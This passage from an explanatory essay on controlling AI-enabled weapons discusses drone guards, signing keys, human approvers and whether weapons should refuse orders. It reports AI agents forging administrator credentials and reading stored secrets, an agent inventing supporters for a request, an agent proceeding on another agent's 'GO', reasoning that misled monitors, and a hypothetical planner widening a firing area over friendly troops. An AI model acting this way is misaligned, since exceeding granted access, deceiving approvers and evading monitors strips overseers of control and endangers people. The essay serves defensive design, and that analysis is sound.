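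Testers could order an unarmed drone swarm to destroy three launchers on a test range that has only two, then check whether the software reports failure or relabels a friendly truck as the third. OpenAI has started to reward models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, and weapon makers could do the same with their software.

Backup devices also help less against something that adapts. Two independent devices seldom fail together by chance, but an attacker searches for a weakness they share. An AI agent stuck on a task may do the same, even if nobody told it to.

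A system's own explanation of its behaviour can mislead a monitor. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed its most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The drone's guard should work the same way, comparing each requested shot with its limits and ignoring the computer's reasons.

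### When an AI agent changes the permission

If an AI agent gains access by itself and changes a firing permission, the incident is both a takeover and a case of runaway AI. No public account describes this happening to a weapon, but OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key and forged administrator credentials on the company's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. If a drone unit kept its signing keys on a similar network, an agent could sign an order that every drone in the unit would accept.

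The defences against a human thief still work against a runaway AI. Fixed limits, short expiry times and a second signature restrict what an attacker can do with one stolen key. The unit should also keep its private keys in separate devices that sign only when a person presses a button, so that an agent in control of the network can't use the keys by itself.

An agent that already has the authority is harder to deal with. Suppose the unit lets an AI planner draw the permitted areas and sign the mission files, and a commander tells it to stop every enemy vehicle that crosses the river. The enemy starts using a ford just outside the approved area. The planner extends the area to cover the ford, and the new boundary also includes the friendly company on the west bank. Nobody has stolen anything, and the file passes every check the drones make.

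Suppose the planner oversteps in one file out of 1,000. At 50 files a night, the unit would send out a bad file every 20 nights on average. A human approver who caught 95 percent of them would reduce that to one every 400 nights. A second copy of the planner used as the approver might catch almost none, because it could misread the order in the same way.

The planner should therefore be able to propose changes that loosen permissions, but never to sign them. Two people should approve each change, as they would for a human planner, and confirm it with the officer who supposedly asked for it. AISI's agent invented people who supported its request, and an approver who only reads messages on a screen could fall for the same trick.

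### Should a weapon be able to refuse?

Suppose a general who has joined a coup, or a thief with both approvers' keys, orders the drones to attack a friendly brigade. Every signature is valid, so drones that always carry out valid orders will attack. Letting the drones refuse orders to attack their own side might save the brigade, but their commander could no longer be sure that they would fire when they should.

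The best argument for obedience is that people can only control what they can predict. A commander who knows exactly what a weapon will do can choose where to use it, and remains responsible for the result. If the weapon judges orders for itself, the commander must predict those judgements too, and the enemy can try to manipulate them. Vehicles with copied friendly markings might trigger a refusal during an attack, and a ship could sink because its defences refused to fire at an incoming missile. Whoever trained the weapon to refuse would also influence which orders the armed forces could carry out, which is close to what the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over in court.

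The best argument for refusal is that it can still work when every other protection has failed. Stolen keys, corrupt approvers and a disloyal commander all produce orders that look genuine, and only something that considers an order's content, as a soldier can, can stop them. Anthropic similarly says its own models should behave appropriately "when other layers fail".

The 2026 incidents offer some evidence on whether AI refusals are dependable, although none involved weapons. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join in the hacking because they judged it unethical. Another paused over the same concern but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. One Anthropic model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but when researchers reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued. A single refusal,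 even a well-reasoned one, is therefore weak evidence that the same system will refuse next time.

The value of refusal depends on how often people misuse the weapon and how often it refuses wrongly. In the earlier worked example, a takeover that nobody stopped led to 60 friendly hits. Suppose a weapon designed to refuse improper orders prevents 80 percent of those hits, or 48, but also rejects 2 percent of proper orders. If each wrong refusal leads to the loss of half a vehicle on average, the force loses one vehicle for every 100 proper orders. Refusal then saves vehicles overall if misuse happens more than once per 4,800 proper orders. If attackers can talk the weapon out of half its justified refusals, the threshold becomes once per 2,400. All these figures are illustrative, and wrong refusals would do more harm if an enemy could cause many of them on the night of an attack.

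Making the refusal a fixed rule removes part of the dilemma. The guard already refuses to fire into a no-fire area, and the makers' IFF rule protects any vehicle that answers correctly. The commander can learn these rules in advance, testers can check them, and a persuasive message cannot override them. An enemy can still exploit them, for instance by driving captured vehicles with working transponders, but the owner can plan for that. The rules also miss some cases that judgement might catch, such as an order to attack friendly troops whose transponders are off and who are outside any mapped no-fire area.

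Fixed rules suit the patrol drone and the ship's gun better, because there is no time to discuss an order. Judgement fits better in the planning software, which can hold back a suspicious order and check with a second person while the drones are still on the ground. In both cases, a system that refuses an order should only withhold fire and report why. If it could also act against whoever gave the order, an enemy could trick it into acting against a loyal commander.
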